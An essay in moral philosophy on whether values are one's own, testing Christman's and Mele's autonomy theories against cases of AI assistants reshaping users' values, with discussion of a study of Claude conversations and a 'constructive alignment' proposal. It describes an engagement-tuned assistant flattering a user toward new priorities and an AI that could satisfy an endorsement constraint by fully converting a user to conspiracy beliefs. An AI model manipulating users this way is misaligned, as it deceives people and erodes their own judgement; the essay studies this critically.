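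Another proposal gives no level of desire special authority and looks for coherence among them all. Marilyn Friedman, for example, held that people are autonomous when their motives, everyday standards and highest principles have become integrated. Christman replies, in a note to *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), that manipulation can also produce a coherent set of desires. Requiring coherence over a whole life does not solve the problem, because a victim of severe conditioning may keep developing in the direction her brainwashers set. Coherence is a useful sign of autonomy only where the influences on a person conflict, as those of family, school and newspapers usually do. An assistant that someone consults every evening for a year may well be more consistent than all of these together, which would make coherence a less useful sign.

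A defender of present endorsement can accept these results. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, discusses *psychological twins*, two people with exactly similar minds, one of whom grew up in the ordinary way while brainwashers gave the other her character against her will. He reads Frankfurt as holding that the twins are equally autonomous. David Shoemaker suggests that they differ in the present because the victim cannot reflect critically on the implanted values. Weimer answers that a brainwasher could leave her powers of reflection intact and make the new values so central that she judges everything else by them. If so, the twins differ only in their history, and anyone who denies that history matters to autonomy must accept that Elsa's love of jazz is as much her own as Daniel's.

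### The conditions of 1991

Christman's theory is a *historical account*, on which how a person acquired a value matters as well as her present attitude to it. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, a person P is autonomous relative to a desire D if three conditions are met. Mele (1993) quotes them word for word in *History and Personal Autonomy*. In substance, they are as follows.

1. *No resistance.* P attended to the process by which D developed and did not resist it, or P did not attend to it but would not have resisted if she had.
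2. *No inhibiting factors.* This lack of resistance, actual or hypothetical, does not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. *Minimal rationality.* P's self-reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Attending to a process means having a reasonably full description of it to think about, whether it was a chain of reasoning or of causes. Resisting it means being moved to try to counteract it, even if the attempt is hopeless. In Christman's example, he slept badly, the coffee has worn off, and he wants to go to bed, though he would rather keep working. The desire would remain however well he understood his body, but it is not autonomous because he would prefer to be without it.

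A value fails the test only if the person would resist the process that formed it. Resisting the value itself is not enough, because people often would not want a desire before they have it, as when they fall in love with a particular person. Christman writes that his autonomy depends on his attitude to how he came to be in love, "not whom I end up loving". The test is therefore much less conservative than the rule, considered by Carroll and colleagues, that every possible self must approve. A heritage supporter who has no wish to become an ecologist can still accept in advance that reading and argument might turn her into one.

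Inhibiting factors are anything that impairs a person's normal ability to reflect, such as drugs or emotional stress. In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman makes an exception for people who chose, with a clear head, to expose themselves to such factors. Requiring only that these factors be absent also stops the regress that troubles Frankfurt, because each act of approval no longer needs another above it.

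Christman uses an internal standard of rationality. A person's beliefs should not openly contradict each other, and her preferences should be transitive. If she prefers a promotion to a holiday and a holiday to a new car, she should also prefer the promotion to the car. The standard does not require true beliefs or good values.

The subservient wife fails the test because she was raised without the chance to weigh her emerging values against reasonable alternatives. Daniel passes because he followed his own progress with jazz and never objected to it. Elsa's contentment depended on drugs and psychological techniques, and if she did not choose those with a clear head, it fails too.

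### The conditions of 2009

Christman soon widened the theory from desires to values, character traits and other states in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele. He later rebuilt it, and the version in *The Politics of Persons* (2009) applies to a characteristic C, meaning a basic value or commitment that organises someone's life. The philosopher Michael Quante quotes its five conditions in *Autonomous by default* (2012), and they are paraphrased below.

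1. *Effective intentions.* The person has the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive skills to form effective intentions on the basis of C.
2. *Capacity for reflection.* She can, in general, reflect critically on C and on her other basic motives.
3. *Reflection on history.* Suppose she reflected on C critically and at length, in varied circumstances, with an adequate account of how C came about.
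4. *Non-alienation.* She would not then feel and judge that C has no place in an acceptable story of her life, as her lasting sense of who she is would tell it.
5. *No distortion.* Nothing that distorts reflection constrains this imagined reflection.

Christman groups the skills and capacity conditions under competence and the other conditions under authenticity. He intends all of them together to be generally sufficient for autonomy.

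The most important change is in what the person judges. In 1991 Christman wrote that if he looked back and found that much of his character came from practices he would not have wanted to mould him, he would not be autonomous with respect to those parts of it. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* (2005), he imagines finding his upbringing too restrictive but accepting how he turned out. He counts the resulting traits as his own, because the test concerns his attitude to a trait given its history, not to the history itself. This is an improvement, since almost everyone can object to something in how they were raised. The history still counts if it would make the person disavow the trait. Christman's example is a revolutionary who remains devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow the cause on learning this,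 her autonomy is in question.

Christman also changed the reaction that defeats autonomy, from resistance to *alienation*. In his sense, people are alienated from a trait when they feel bad about it, find it constricting, like an external force, and want to reject it and change it as far as possible. He prefers this test to Frankfurt's identification, which can mean two things. Admitting that a trait is part of you is too weak a test, since an addict can admit that much. Approving of it wholeheartedly is too strong, because most people have traits that they regard with mixed feelings or irony. Requiring only that people not be alienated from a trait allows for mixed feelings but rules out traits they repudiate.

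Quante objects that Christman's theory is still ambiguous, because it depends on what counts as alienation. If any failure to affirm a trait wholeheartedly counts, the theory is as demanding as the one it replaces. If alienation must be deep enough to leave someone unable to present a settled sense of herself, almost nothing short of a breakdown defeats autonomy. Quante thinks the second reading fits Christman's words best, but finds it too weak. He is right that most real cases lie in between. A member who feels uneasy on learning how the AI influenced her, but doesn't want to give up her concern for wetlands, is not alienated on Christman's definition, so her value counts as her own. That may be the right answer, but it means the test will rule out only fairly dramatic cases.

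The revision also handles parenthood, which was a difficulty for Ammann's account. Christman requires people to be able to alter a trait only if they feel alienated from it. An addict who feels alienated from his addiction but cannot change it is therefore not autonomous, even if he sees his condition clearly. A parent can be autonomous even if she could never stop loving her child, as long as she does not feel alienated from that love.

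### Why the person judges, and not a list of bad processes

In a note to *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman argues against listing processes that always make a value non-autonomous, such as hypnosis, brainwashing and subliminal messages. For any process, he says, he can imagine someone who, in strange enough circumstances, would autonomously want her choices formed that way. For her, the process would be an unusual means of governing herself. An everyday example is a smoker who pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgusting.

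Christman also has a political reason, which comes from Isaiah Berlin. If outsiders can decide what a person's "real" self wants, they can bully her in the name of her own freedom. Christman argues that his standard guards against this because it refers only to the relations among the person's own beliefs and desires, which outsiders are rarely in a position to know better than she does.

The argument from strange cases shows only that any list needs exceptions, which is not enough for Christman. A list could allow for the smoker, who agreed to the hypnosis, by covering only what people have not agreed to. Christman also relies on a list of factors that distort reflection, including drugs, torture, intimidation and an education that leaves little room for questions, and he does not leave it to the person to say whether they distorted hers. So on his view the person judges her values, but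 an external standard determines whether she was fit to judge. The political argument is stronger, and it applies directly to a group like the association. If heritage supporters could write the list after the recount, they would be tempted to include whatever happened to the twelve.

### Alice, Ann and Beth

Mele's 1993 paper distinguishes between developing a desire autonomously, continuing to possess it autonomously, and acting autonomously under its influence, which Christman's first theory did not. His example is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience directly. She succeeds in developing an irresistible craving. Later she concludes that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and that she should get rid of the craving at once, but she can't. She chose the process with a clear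 head and never resisted it, so the craving counts as autonomous under Christman's 1991 conditions, although it plainly no longer is. Mele proposes that someone possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to shed it.

Mele also found the rationality condition too strict in one respect. Christman had written that conflicting desires make an action unfree, giving the example of a sprinter overwhelmed by the urge to run while also wanting to stop. Mele imagines that a spectator's shout gives the sprinter a faint desire not to start, but that she has a considered policy of ignoring such shouts because of past pranks. She runs, and the faint desire does not make her action any less her own.

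Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality as well, which Mele called a step in a promising direction. Christman's later theory handles the Alice case more fully. She now wants to get rid of the craving but can't, so she is alienated from it whatever she thought at the start.

Mele's other case, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is harder for the later theory. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, every day, and loves it. Beth cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers study Ann and secretly replace Beth's priorities with Ann's. When Beth now reflects on her life, she finds that her values support total devotion to philosophy, and she embraces it. Mele thinks Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's is not,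 because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her practically unable to shed her new values.

On the most natural reading of the 1991 conditions, Christman agrees with Mele about Beth, because the earlier Beth would have fought the change had she known what was happening. The 2009 conditions depend on how the present Beth would react on reflection. She would learn what the dean did, and Ann has nothing comparable to learn, but she would judge it by Ann's priorities. She might well be furious about the method and grateful for the outcome. Weimer argues more generally that a hypothetical reaction depends on the person's present mental structure, which makes it hard for the revised theory to tell psychological twins apart.

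| Case | Conditions of 1991 | Conditions of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chose her craving and now wants to be rid of it | Her own | Not her own |
| A man resents his strict upbringing but accepts the character it gave him | Not his own | His own |
| Brainwashers gave Beth priorities that she now embraces | Not her own | Her own, unless the brainwashing distorts her reflection |

Christman could reply in two ways. The first is that Beth remembers decades of caring about other things, so she may be unable to fit a sudden devotion to philosophy into an acceptable story of her life. This is plausible if the change happens all at once, but less so if it takes a year and involves many small decisions that each made sense to her at the time. The second is that the implanted priorities distort her reflection, so her approval does not count. This reply depends on what counts as distortion, which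 is itself a problem.

### Is there a fact about what she would have thought?

Both versions of the theory rest on a reaction that may never have happened, and it can be unclear what that reaction would have been. It could depend on who explains the history, how they describe it and the person's mood at the time. Christman allows a description at any level the person can understand, as long as it does not plainly contradict a deeper, true one. His 2009 conditions also require sustained reflection in varied circumstances, which should even out passing moods. But someone might still repudiate a value in half of those circumstances and accept it in the other half, and then the theory does not settle whether the person holds the value autonomously.

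This problem is less damaging if the theory does not need a verdict on everyone. Quante recommends a *default-and-challenge* structure, in which people count as autonomous until someone gives a specific reason to doubt it. The twelve members would then not have to prove anything about hypothetical reflection, and a heritage supporter who doubted one member's autonomy would have to point to something in that member's history.

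The reviewer of *The Politics of Persons* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that the condition is too weak, because a person could spend her whole life in "the deepest dogmatic slumber" and still be fully autonomous, provided that reflection would not have alienated her. The reviewer adds that the condition lets outsiders decide what she would have thought, which is hard to reconcile with Christman's insistence that people should speak for themselves. The reviewer would require at least some actual reflection.

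Christman has reasons for not requiring people to actually reflect. One is that reflection can do harm, as in his example of a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her marriage. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake her partner and the marriage. Christman also argues that in collective decisions people have the authority to speak for their values because committing to those values is up to them, not because they know themselves especially well. This answers an outsider who claims to know someone's mind better than she does, but not the worry about imagined reactions. In a dispute among living people, it is easier to tell the person what happened and ask her. One conversation is not sustained reflection, so her answer would be evidence of what such reflection would show, but not proof.

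### Nobody creates her first values

Any theory that traces values to their origins must eventually account for the values people form as children. The philosopher Robert Noggle takes up this problem in *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005). If a value is a person's own only when it comes from a self that already had values of its own, then a person's earliest values are not their own, because there was no earlier self to produce or approve them. It is then hard to see how any values built on them could be the person's own.

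*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) adapts from Galen Strawson a related puzzle that also arises at every later stage. If a new value is continuous with the values a person already has, she is only working out the implications of who she was. If it is not, it seems to come from outside her. Callard's solution is aspiration, in which the change can depend on a value the person is still trying to acquire, such as Daniel's love of jazz.

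Christman responds to the problem of first values by saying that his theory requires only that a person would not reject the values she received, not that she created herself. He counts some of his own basic traits as autonomous although he had no say in them at the time. He also restricts the theory to adults whose childhoods were not manipulative, and admits that this is "a highly artificial assumption". The restriction matters because an upbringing supplies the standards by which people later judge it, so they will always approve of a sufficiently effective one. The problem is milder for an adult who starts talking to an AI at forty, because she can judge its influence by values she already had. A child who grows up with an AI tutor may have no such earlier values.

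### Can willing subservience be autonomous?

Christman's theory is *content-neutral*, meaning that a desire with any content could in principle be autonomous. He accepts that this includes evil, self-sacrificing and slavish desires. If the subservient wife had formed her values while thinking clearly and aware of alternatives, and would still accept them after long reflection on their history, her subservience would count as autonomous.

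Several philosophers think this result is wrong and defend *substantive accounts*, on which some values or social conditions are incompatible with autonomy however they came about. Natalie Stoljar argues that preferences based on oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous, even if the woman who has them bargains shrewdly and reflects on what she wants. Marina Oshana focuses on the person's situation and argues that someone controlled by others is not self-governing, however contentedly she entered the arrangement. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann 2008) distinguishes constitutively relational accounts like this one, on which a person's social standing is part of what autonomy is, from causally relational accounts, on which social circumstances only help or hinder its development. Paul Benson at first held that a free agent must be able to criticise her actions by the norms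 that really apply to them, but later required instead that she have a sense of her own worth.

Christman replied to Benson's early view in 1991. Benson's example was a little girl who plays where her parents have forbidden it and is too young to see why she shouldn't. Christman agrees that she may not be fully free, but he attributes this to her undeveloped powers of reflection. An adult egoist who understands other people's interests and dismisses them seems free enough. He adds that people disagree deeply about morality, and nobody waits for them to agree before judging whether someone acted freely. Finally, self-government seems valuable even when people use it badly. A person who deliberately commits a wrong has something of great value that a person who commits the same wrong under a hypnotist's control lacks.

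These are good arguments against building correct values into autonomy, though Knutzen objects that theories like Christman's tend, arbitrarily, to allow that ignorance of the facts can undermine autonomy but not that blindness to what matters can. Christman could answer that facts are easier to agree on, which is often true. His arguments are much weaker against Oshana, whose condition concerns power and not morality. The wife who reflects and stays has made her own choice, but it is odd to say that she governs her life afterwards if her husband makes every decision in it. Perhaps both descriptions are right, and owning one's values and being in charge of one's life are two different things to value.

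A substantive account that prescribes correct values is no more useful to principals who share an AI than any other test of content. But they could agree, without taking a view on ecology, that a member whose job or housing depends on pleasing an ecology campaigner is in a poor position to speak for herself.

### A user who comes to value ambition over family

Suppose Ruth, a hospital pharmacist with two children, has always put her family before her career. She begins using an AI assistant to prepare for an interview and keeps talking to it most evenings for eight months. By the end she wants to run the department, volunteers for weekend shifts and misses school events without much regret. She says, sincerely, that ambition now matters more to her than family life. She does not know that the developer tuned the assistant to keep people talking. With Ruth, this led it to give long, admiring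 replies about work and short, flat ones about the children.

Under Christman's 1991 conditions, the question about resistance is hypothetical, because Ruth never attended to the process. Suppose someone had told her in the second month about the tuning and its effect on the replies. If she would then have closed the account or tried to correct for the flattery, her new priority fails the test. It does not matter that she had no wish to become more ambitious, since she might have been willing to let a frank mentor talk her into it. She might also have objected to the same trick used in favour of her family.

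If she would have shrugged and carried on, her state of mind matters. If she shrugged at midnight after a double shift, in a month when she was lonely and afraid of losing her job, her reaction may reflect stress more than acceptance, and Christman would not count it.

The rationality condition is easy for her to meet. She would fail it if she wanted the promotion in order to have more time at home while knowing that heads of department have less. A mistaken belief would not make her fail. If the assistant had falsely told her that research shows children do not mind a parent's absence, her beliefs would still be consistent with each other. The falsehood would matter only to the question of whether she would resist the process, because a full description of the process would include it, and few people would be happy to learn that a made-up finding had changed their priorities.

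The 2009 conditions apply because the ranking of ambition over family is the kind of value that organises a life, which a new taste in music usually is not. Ruth is competent, since she makes plans, carries them out and can think critically about them. The remaining question is how she would react now if she read the transcripts with an explanation of the tuning, and thought about them at work, on a Sunday with the children, and again after a month without the assistant.

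If she finds the ambition itself repellent, feels that it belongs to someone else and wants to be rid of it, it is not her own. But she might be angry with the developer and still keep the ambition. Perhaps she turned down two promotions in her thirties out of guilt, and leading a department fits the story of her life better than another decade of refusing promotions would. The ambition is then her own by the 2009 conditions, although it failed those of 1991 if the earlier Ruth would have resisted. This is a milder form of Beth's case, and the 2009 verdict is easier to accept here because the flattery seems to have brought out something already in Ruth, whereas Beth's brainwashers gave her values she did not have. Ruth's husband may remember relevant facts, such as whether she ever talked about those promotions, but his disapproval does not make the ambition any less hers.

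Ruth might also defend her ambition by saying that her guilt about the children was only ever weakness. That is an ordinary reason if she has believed it since her twenties. But if she got the idea from the assistant in the fifth month, she is using one result of the conversations to justify another. Her approval then counts only if the conversations did not distort her reflection. Christman's examples of distortion, such as drugs, torture and a closed education, do not settle whether eight months of flattery also counts.

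## When the AI has also shaped the person's reflection

It is hard to tell whether eight months of flattery distorted Ruth's reflection, and harder still if she reflects by talking to the assistant. Suppose she asks whether it has changed her, and it warmly replies that the ambition was always there and she has only now allowed herself to feel it. She thinks this over and agrees. The reply might be true, but her agreement is poor evidence for it, because the conversations that encouraged the ambition also gave her the terms she uses to judge it.

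This is a form of the regress problem for Frankfurt's account, since another level of approval helps only if the influence has not reached that level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a further objection, that reflection is often just rationalisation.

Some invented numbers show how much is lost. Christman's test asks what a person would think after undistorted reflection, and her actual reflection is evidence of that. Suppose that undistorted reflection would lead people to keep half of their new values and repudiate the other half. When they reflect alone, they approve of 90% of the values they would keep and 20% of those they would repudiate. If someone approves of a value, the chance that it is one she would keep rises from 50% to

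$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.2}\approx 82\%.$$

Now suppose people reflect with a reassuring assistant, and the two approval rates rise to 99% and 90%. Approval then raises the chance only to 52%. But if someone rejects a value, the chance that undistorted reflection would also reject it is 91% with the assistant, compared with 89% without it. So an influence that encourages approval can make approval almost useless as evidence without making objections less credible.

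### Ways to stop the regress

One reply is to disregard reflection that took place under distorting conditions, as Christman's theory does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describe such conditions as rather stringent. Endorsement does not count if circumstances effectively prevent reflection, and it is unclear whether victims of severe oppression meet that requirement. But Ruth's assistant takes part in her reflection rather than preventing it, so the theory needs an account of when taking part becomes distortion.

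If every influence on reflection counted as distortion, everyone's reflection would be distorted, since friends, books and moods all affect it. If an influence counted only when the person would object to it, finding out whether she would object would take another round of reflection, and the regress would start again. The standard therefore can't depend on her approval. A plausible standard is whether the influence made her worse at noticing and weighing reasons. By that standard, Ruth would need the transcripts, a truthful explanation of the tuning, and a case against her ambition as strong as the case for it. An assistant could provide all of this, but Ruth couldn't tell from the conversation alone whether it had, so somebody else would have to check.

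A second reply is to require that the person reach the same verdict in varied circumstances, as Christman's 2009 conditions do. But the circumstances must vary in the respect under suspicion, which here is the AI's involvement. If Ruth reflects at work, on a Sunday and on holiday, but always by talking to the assistant, the same distortion could affect all three verdicts. Asking another company's chatbot may not help much either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, describes users who came to believe they were time-travellers or divine incarnations, and who often cited agreement from other AI systems as further evidence.

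Some of the reflection therefore has to happen without an AI, preferably with someone who is willing to disagree. A month without the assistant would give some evidence about which values are the person's own, but it would not be decisive. The effects of conditioning can persist after it stops, so a value that survives the month may still be induced. The person may also lose a value that was their own but needed support, as when someone gives up running after their running partner moves away.

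Christman raises the worry that even his account seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. A third reply therefore drops the demand for endorsement and requires only basic competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bernard Berofsky and Diana Meyers for accounts on which autonomy consists of abilities such as deliberating rationally and responding to reasons. On these accounts, autonomy doesn't depend on a chain of approvals that has to end somewhere. They also fit the idea that most adults should have basic autonomy, the status of being able to speak for oneself.

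The drawback is that competence does not distinguish one value from another. Ruth can deliberate competently, so her ambition passes, and so does the devotion to philosophy that brainwashers gave Beth. The *Notes* also mention an objection from the philosopher Richard Arneson and others that any threshold of competence is arbitrary. It is hard to explain why a small difference in rational ability should matter so much at the threshold when large differences above it do not matter.

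For someone who reflects with an AI, competence should at least include being able to reflect without it. Ruth could put her phone in a drawer and try to give the best reasons for and against working weekends. If she can't, that is a reason to doubt her present account of her values. Even if she can, flattery may have produced her ambition, so competence is only a sensible minimum. The most practical further test for people who share an AI is to compare what someone thinks with it and without it, because this does not require a complete theory of distortion.

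### How often people ask Claude for moral verdicts

Sharma and colleagues studied how often conversations with an AI could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Two of the four, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, list Anthropic as their affiliation, so the company had a stake in the results, though the results are not especially favourable to it. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, are at the University of Toronto, and Douglas is also at ACS Research Group.

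A person is *situationally disempowered*, in their terms, to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She may believe the forest matters, but a conversation with an AI may put her under unconscious pressure to accept that economic needs should come first. Her judgement would then be inauthentic even if she had all the facts right, and the same would be true if the pressure went the other way.

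Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep guiding principles, which they think each person has to discover for herself. They call a judgement inauthentic when it departs from those principles. If the conversations had also changed the principles, the new judgement would fit them and so would not count as inauthentic. The study is therefore about people who misjudge by their own standards, which is related to a change of values but different from it.

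A person's deepest values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out those with little bearing on the question, leaving 110,233. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. On the value-judgement scale, "moderate" meant that the user regularly treated the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong, and "severe" meant that the user systematically handed moral judgement over to it. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus 4.5 also checked for signs of actual distortion, such as regret.

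To check the ratings, a person gave 350 labels to 50 other conversations, rating each on seven scales. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of the labels exactly and was within one step on 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-step scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one step only on the severe cases. In a separate test, the screening model wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings put at moderate or severe for some kind of distortion.

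About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. The rate for distorted value judgements was lower, though still above one in 10,000. Moderate cases were more common. In total, 7,883 conversations, or about one in 190, had moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgement. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users in flagged conversations typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was abusive, and they rarely pushed back when Claude gave a definite verdict.

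The model found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. Some people had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The model found no case of completed distortion of value judgement. Sharma and colleagues do not take this as evidence that none occurred, since people may notice the problem only years later, or never tell the AI. They also had no confirmed example of such a case to test the classifier on, so they could not show that it would recognise one. And someone whose values had changed thoroughly would not regret the change. The method works best on people who still hold enough of their old values to object, so it would miss Beth.

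The finding about approval comes from a different dataset, in which Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. This does not show that people like having their judgement distorted, because only some users leave ratings, a rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that declined to give a verdict. But if users had noticed the potential for distortion and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower.

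Approval was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where the classifier found completed distortion of value judgements or actions, partly because regret was one of the signs it looked for. The classifier evidently flagged some value-judgement cases in these data, although it had found none in the December sample. The approval pattern resembles the invented numbers above, in which objections were informative but approval meant little.

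Approval also matters because developers use it in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies by how well they match human preferences, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. So this part of the training did little to make Claude more or less likely to give verdicts.

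### Deference and distortion

The study's "value judgement distortion potential" is largely a measure of *deference*, which means letting someone else's judgement replace one's own. Sharma and colleagues explicitly distinguish deference from distortion. Children defer to their parents, and some adults willingly give others authority over them. A doctor has considerable power over what patients believe and which treatments they can get, which creates potential for harm, but a good doctor uses that power in the patient's interests. The 7,883 conversations show people asking an AI to judge for them, but not how many ended up with judgements at odds with their own values.

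Deference can leave a person's values intact. Suppose a member of the association cares about future generations, knows little about wetlands, and asks the AI which cause would help future generations most. If the advice is honest and she knows she is relying on it, she has used the AI much as she might use an accountant. One way to tell whether she is deferring is to ask whether she would change her vote if the AI changed its advice. If so, she has not acquired a concern for wetlands. If she would argue with the AI instead, she probably has, and we can then ask how she acquired it. Deference becomes distortion when she mistakes the AI's verdict for her own conviction and the verdict conflicts with what she cares about.

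Both members would appear in the recount as ecology supporters. But if all twelve were deferring to the AI, their support would last only as long as its advice did, and the association would have counted the AI's judgment twelve times.

### Judging influence by where the person ends up

Designers could accept that AI will shape people's values and try to govern how it does so. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose this in *Constructive Alignment*, partly because they think requiring every possible self to approve, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, would too often lead the AI to do nothing. Instead, the AI would try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints. It should not set her short-term wants against her deeper values. She should endorse the course of events at the end. The AI should limit how far and how fast it changes her preferences, and it should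 not worsen factual errors that affect them. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The constraint on endorsement uses the person's final preferences. Write $\tau$ for the whole course of events and $\theta_T$ for her preferences at the end. Then $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$ measures how dissatisfied she is, looking back, compared with some readily available alternative. The constraint is

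$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the amount of dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

An AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and his case shows what happens when the AI has induced a person's final preferences. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, so here it means the gap between Bob's total for what happened and his total for the course he would have liked best.

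| What the AI does over ten steps | Bob at the end | His total for this course | His total for his favourite course | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Natural | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Conspiracy content for five steps, then nothing | Natural | −450 | 100 | 550 |
| Conspiracy content throughout | Conspiracy theorist | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Leaving Bob alone and converting him completely both satisfy the constraint, because neither leaves him dissatisfied. The AI fails it by stopping halfway, because Bob then recovers enough to resent the influence. An AI that had already shown him five steps of content could therefore satisfy the constraint by continuing, but not by stopping.

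The other constraints have to deal with this. The limit on influence compares the person's preferences with those she would have had under a baseline policy. If the baseline is doing nothing, the limit protects Bob, but it also stops Diana's AI trainer from getting her off the couch, because the two cases have the same numbers. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to depend on context, and suggest a human tutor for education. A human trainer could be the baseline for Diana, but then the choice of baseline, not the limit itself, separates her case from Bob's.

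The constraint on factual error distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's more directly, since conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs and a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. But Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors, not to moral disagreement, so it does little to protect Ruth, who may have learned nothing false. She depends mostly on the limit on influence, and eight months of gradual flattery might stay within that limit if the baseline were an encouraging human mentor.

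When a change of values involves no factual error, then, the answer depends largely on a baseline that Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open. They acknowledge that such choices reflect normative commitments. It would be better to ask people beforehand which methods of influence they accept, using the preferences about preference change that Franklin and colleagues describe, and to ask afterwards whether they endorse the result. If Bob had ruled out propaganda at the start, his approval at the end would then not be enough.

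### Dialogues that help people state their values

An AI can also take part in reflection by asking people to explain their judgements. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built such a system on GPT-3.5, an early, comparatively weak language model. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent gather apples in a small grid of orchards with different owners, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The system guessed which features of the behaviour each participant was relying on and suggested others to consider. Participants explained why these did or did not matter to them. The system then asked about the example it was least sure how to classify. Finally, a language model read the whole conversation and predicted how the participant would judge new examples.

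Participants understood respect in very different ways. Blair and colleagues identified twelve features that people used, and only one pair used the same set. Predictions based on the full dialogue had a balanced accuracy of 68%, against 59% for a version without the reflective exchange. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score about 50%. A second study asked nine people about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Accuracy rose from 53% to 65%, but with so few participants the size of that gain is very uncertain.

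In these conversations, the participants gave the verdicts and the system asked for their reasons, whereas in the ones that Sharma and colleagues flagged, users asked Claude for a verdict and it gave one. Still, several participants said in interviews that the system's guesses and suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be one, since people often discover what they think by considering a case they had overlooked.

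The improvement in accuracy cannot show whether they are right. Participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, so the predictions may have improved because the system had learned what they valued, or because they had adopted some of its suggestions. To separate these explanations, researchers could give similar participants different suggestions and see whether their definitions of respect diverged. They could also ask participants to label the same examples before the dialogue and again some weeks later.

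The association could use such a system to help members say why they support a cause, preferably a system that played no part in changing their minds. The complete transcript would let a member see which reasons she raised herself and which the system suggested. If every reason she gave for protecting wetlands came from the system, the value could still be authentic, because people also learn from suggestions. But it would be a good reason to repeat the exercise with different suggestions and see whether she gave the same answer.

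## Adaptive preferences: wanting less because less is on offer

Ruth's assistant influenced her by talking to her. An AI can also change what people value without talking to them about it, because it often controls what they can get. If a music service stops suggesting choral recordings, or an assistant loses a function that its users relied on, some of those users will eventually adjust to what remains and stop wanting what they lost, even though nobody flattered them or argued with them.

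The best-known account of this process is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them sour. Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarianism, which in the version he discusses judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox seems to lose nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But Elster argues that the fox thinks them sour only because he is convinced he will never have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

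Elster calls a preference that has shifted in this way *adaptive*. Wanting many things one cannot have is a strain, which people may escape without deciding to. Elster compares this to reducing *cognitive dissonance*, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of clashing attitudes. Something like a drive lowers the value a person places on whatever is out of reach, and she notices at most that she no longer cares about it.

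### Learning, planning and manipulation

In an essay for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Elster distinguishes adaptation from other processes that can leave people wanting what they have. Suppose a farm worker who dreaded moving to the city comes to prefer it after some years there. He may have learned what city life is like, in which case going back to the countryside will not by itself restore his old preference, because he keeps that knowledge. If he had only got used to the city, or resigned himself to it, his preference would be liable to reverse. Elster treats reversal as the practical sign of adaptation but admits that it is imperfect, because some addictions do not reverse either, even though becoming addicted is not learning.

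*Character planning* means deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended. The planner knows that she is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a second-order desire to have different wants. Elster thinks planning usually raises the value of what a person has, while adaptation lowers the value of what she lacks. A man in an imperfect marriage, for example, can cultivate an appreciation of his wife's good points, or he can dwell on the defects of the women who refused him. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, making people meeker than their situation requires. These are only tendencies, so telling planning from adaptation generally requires looking at how the want formed.

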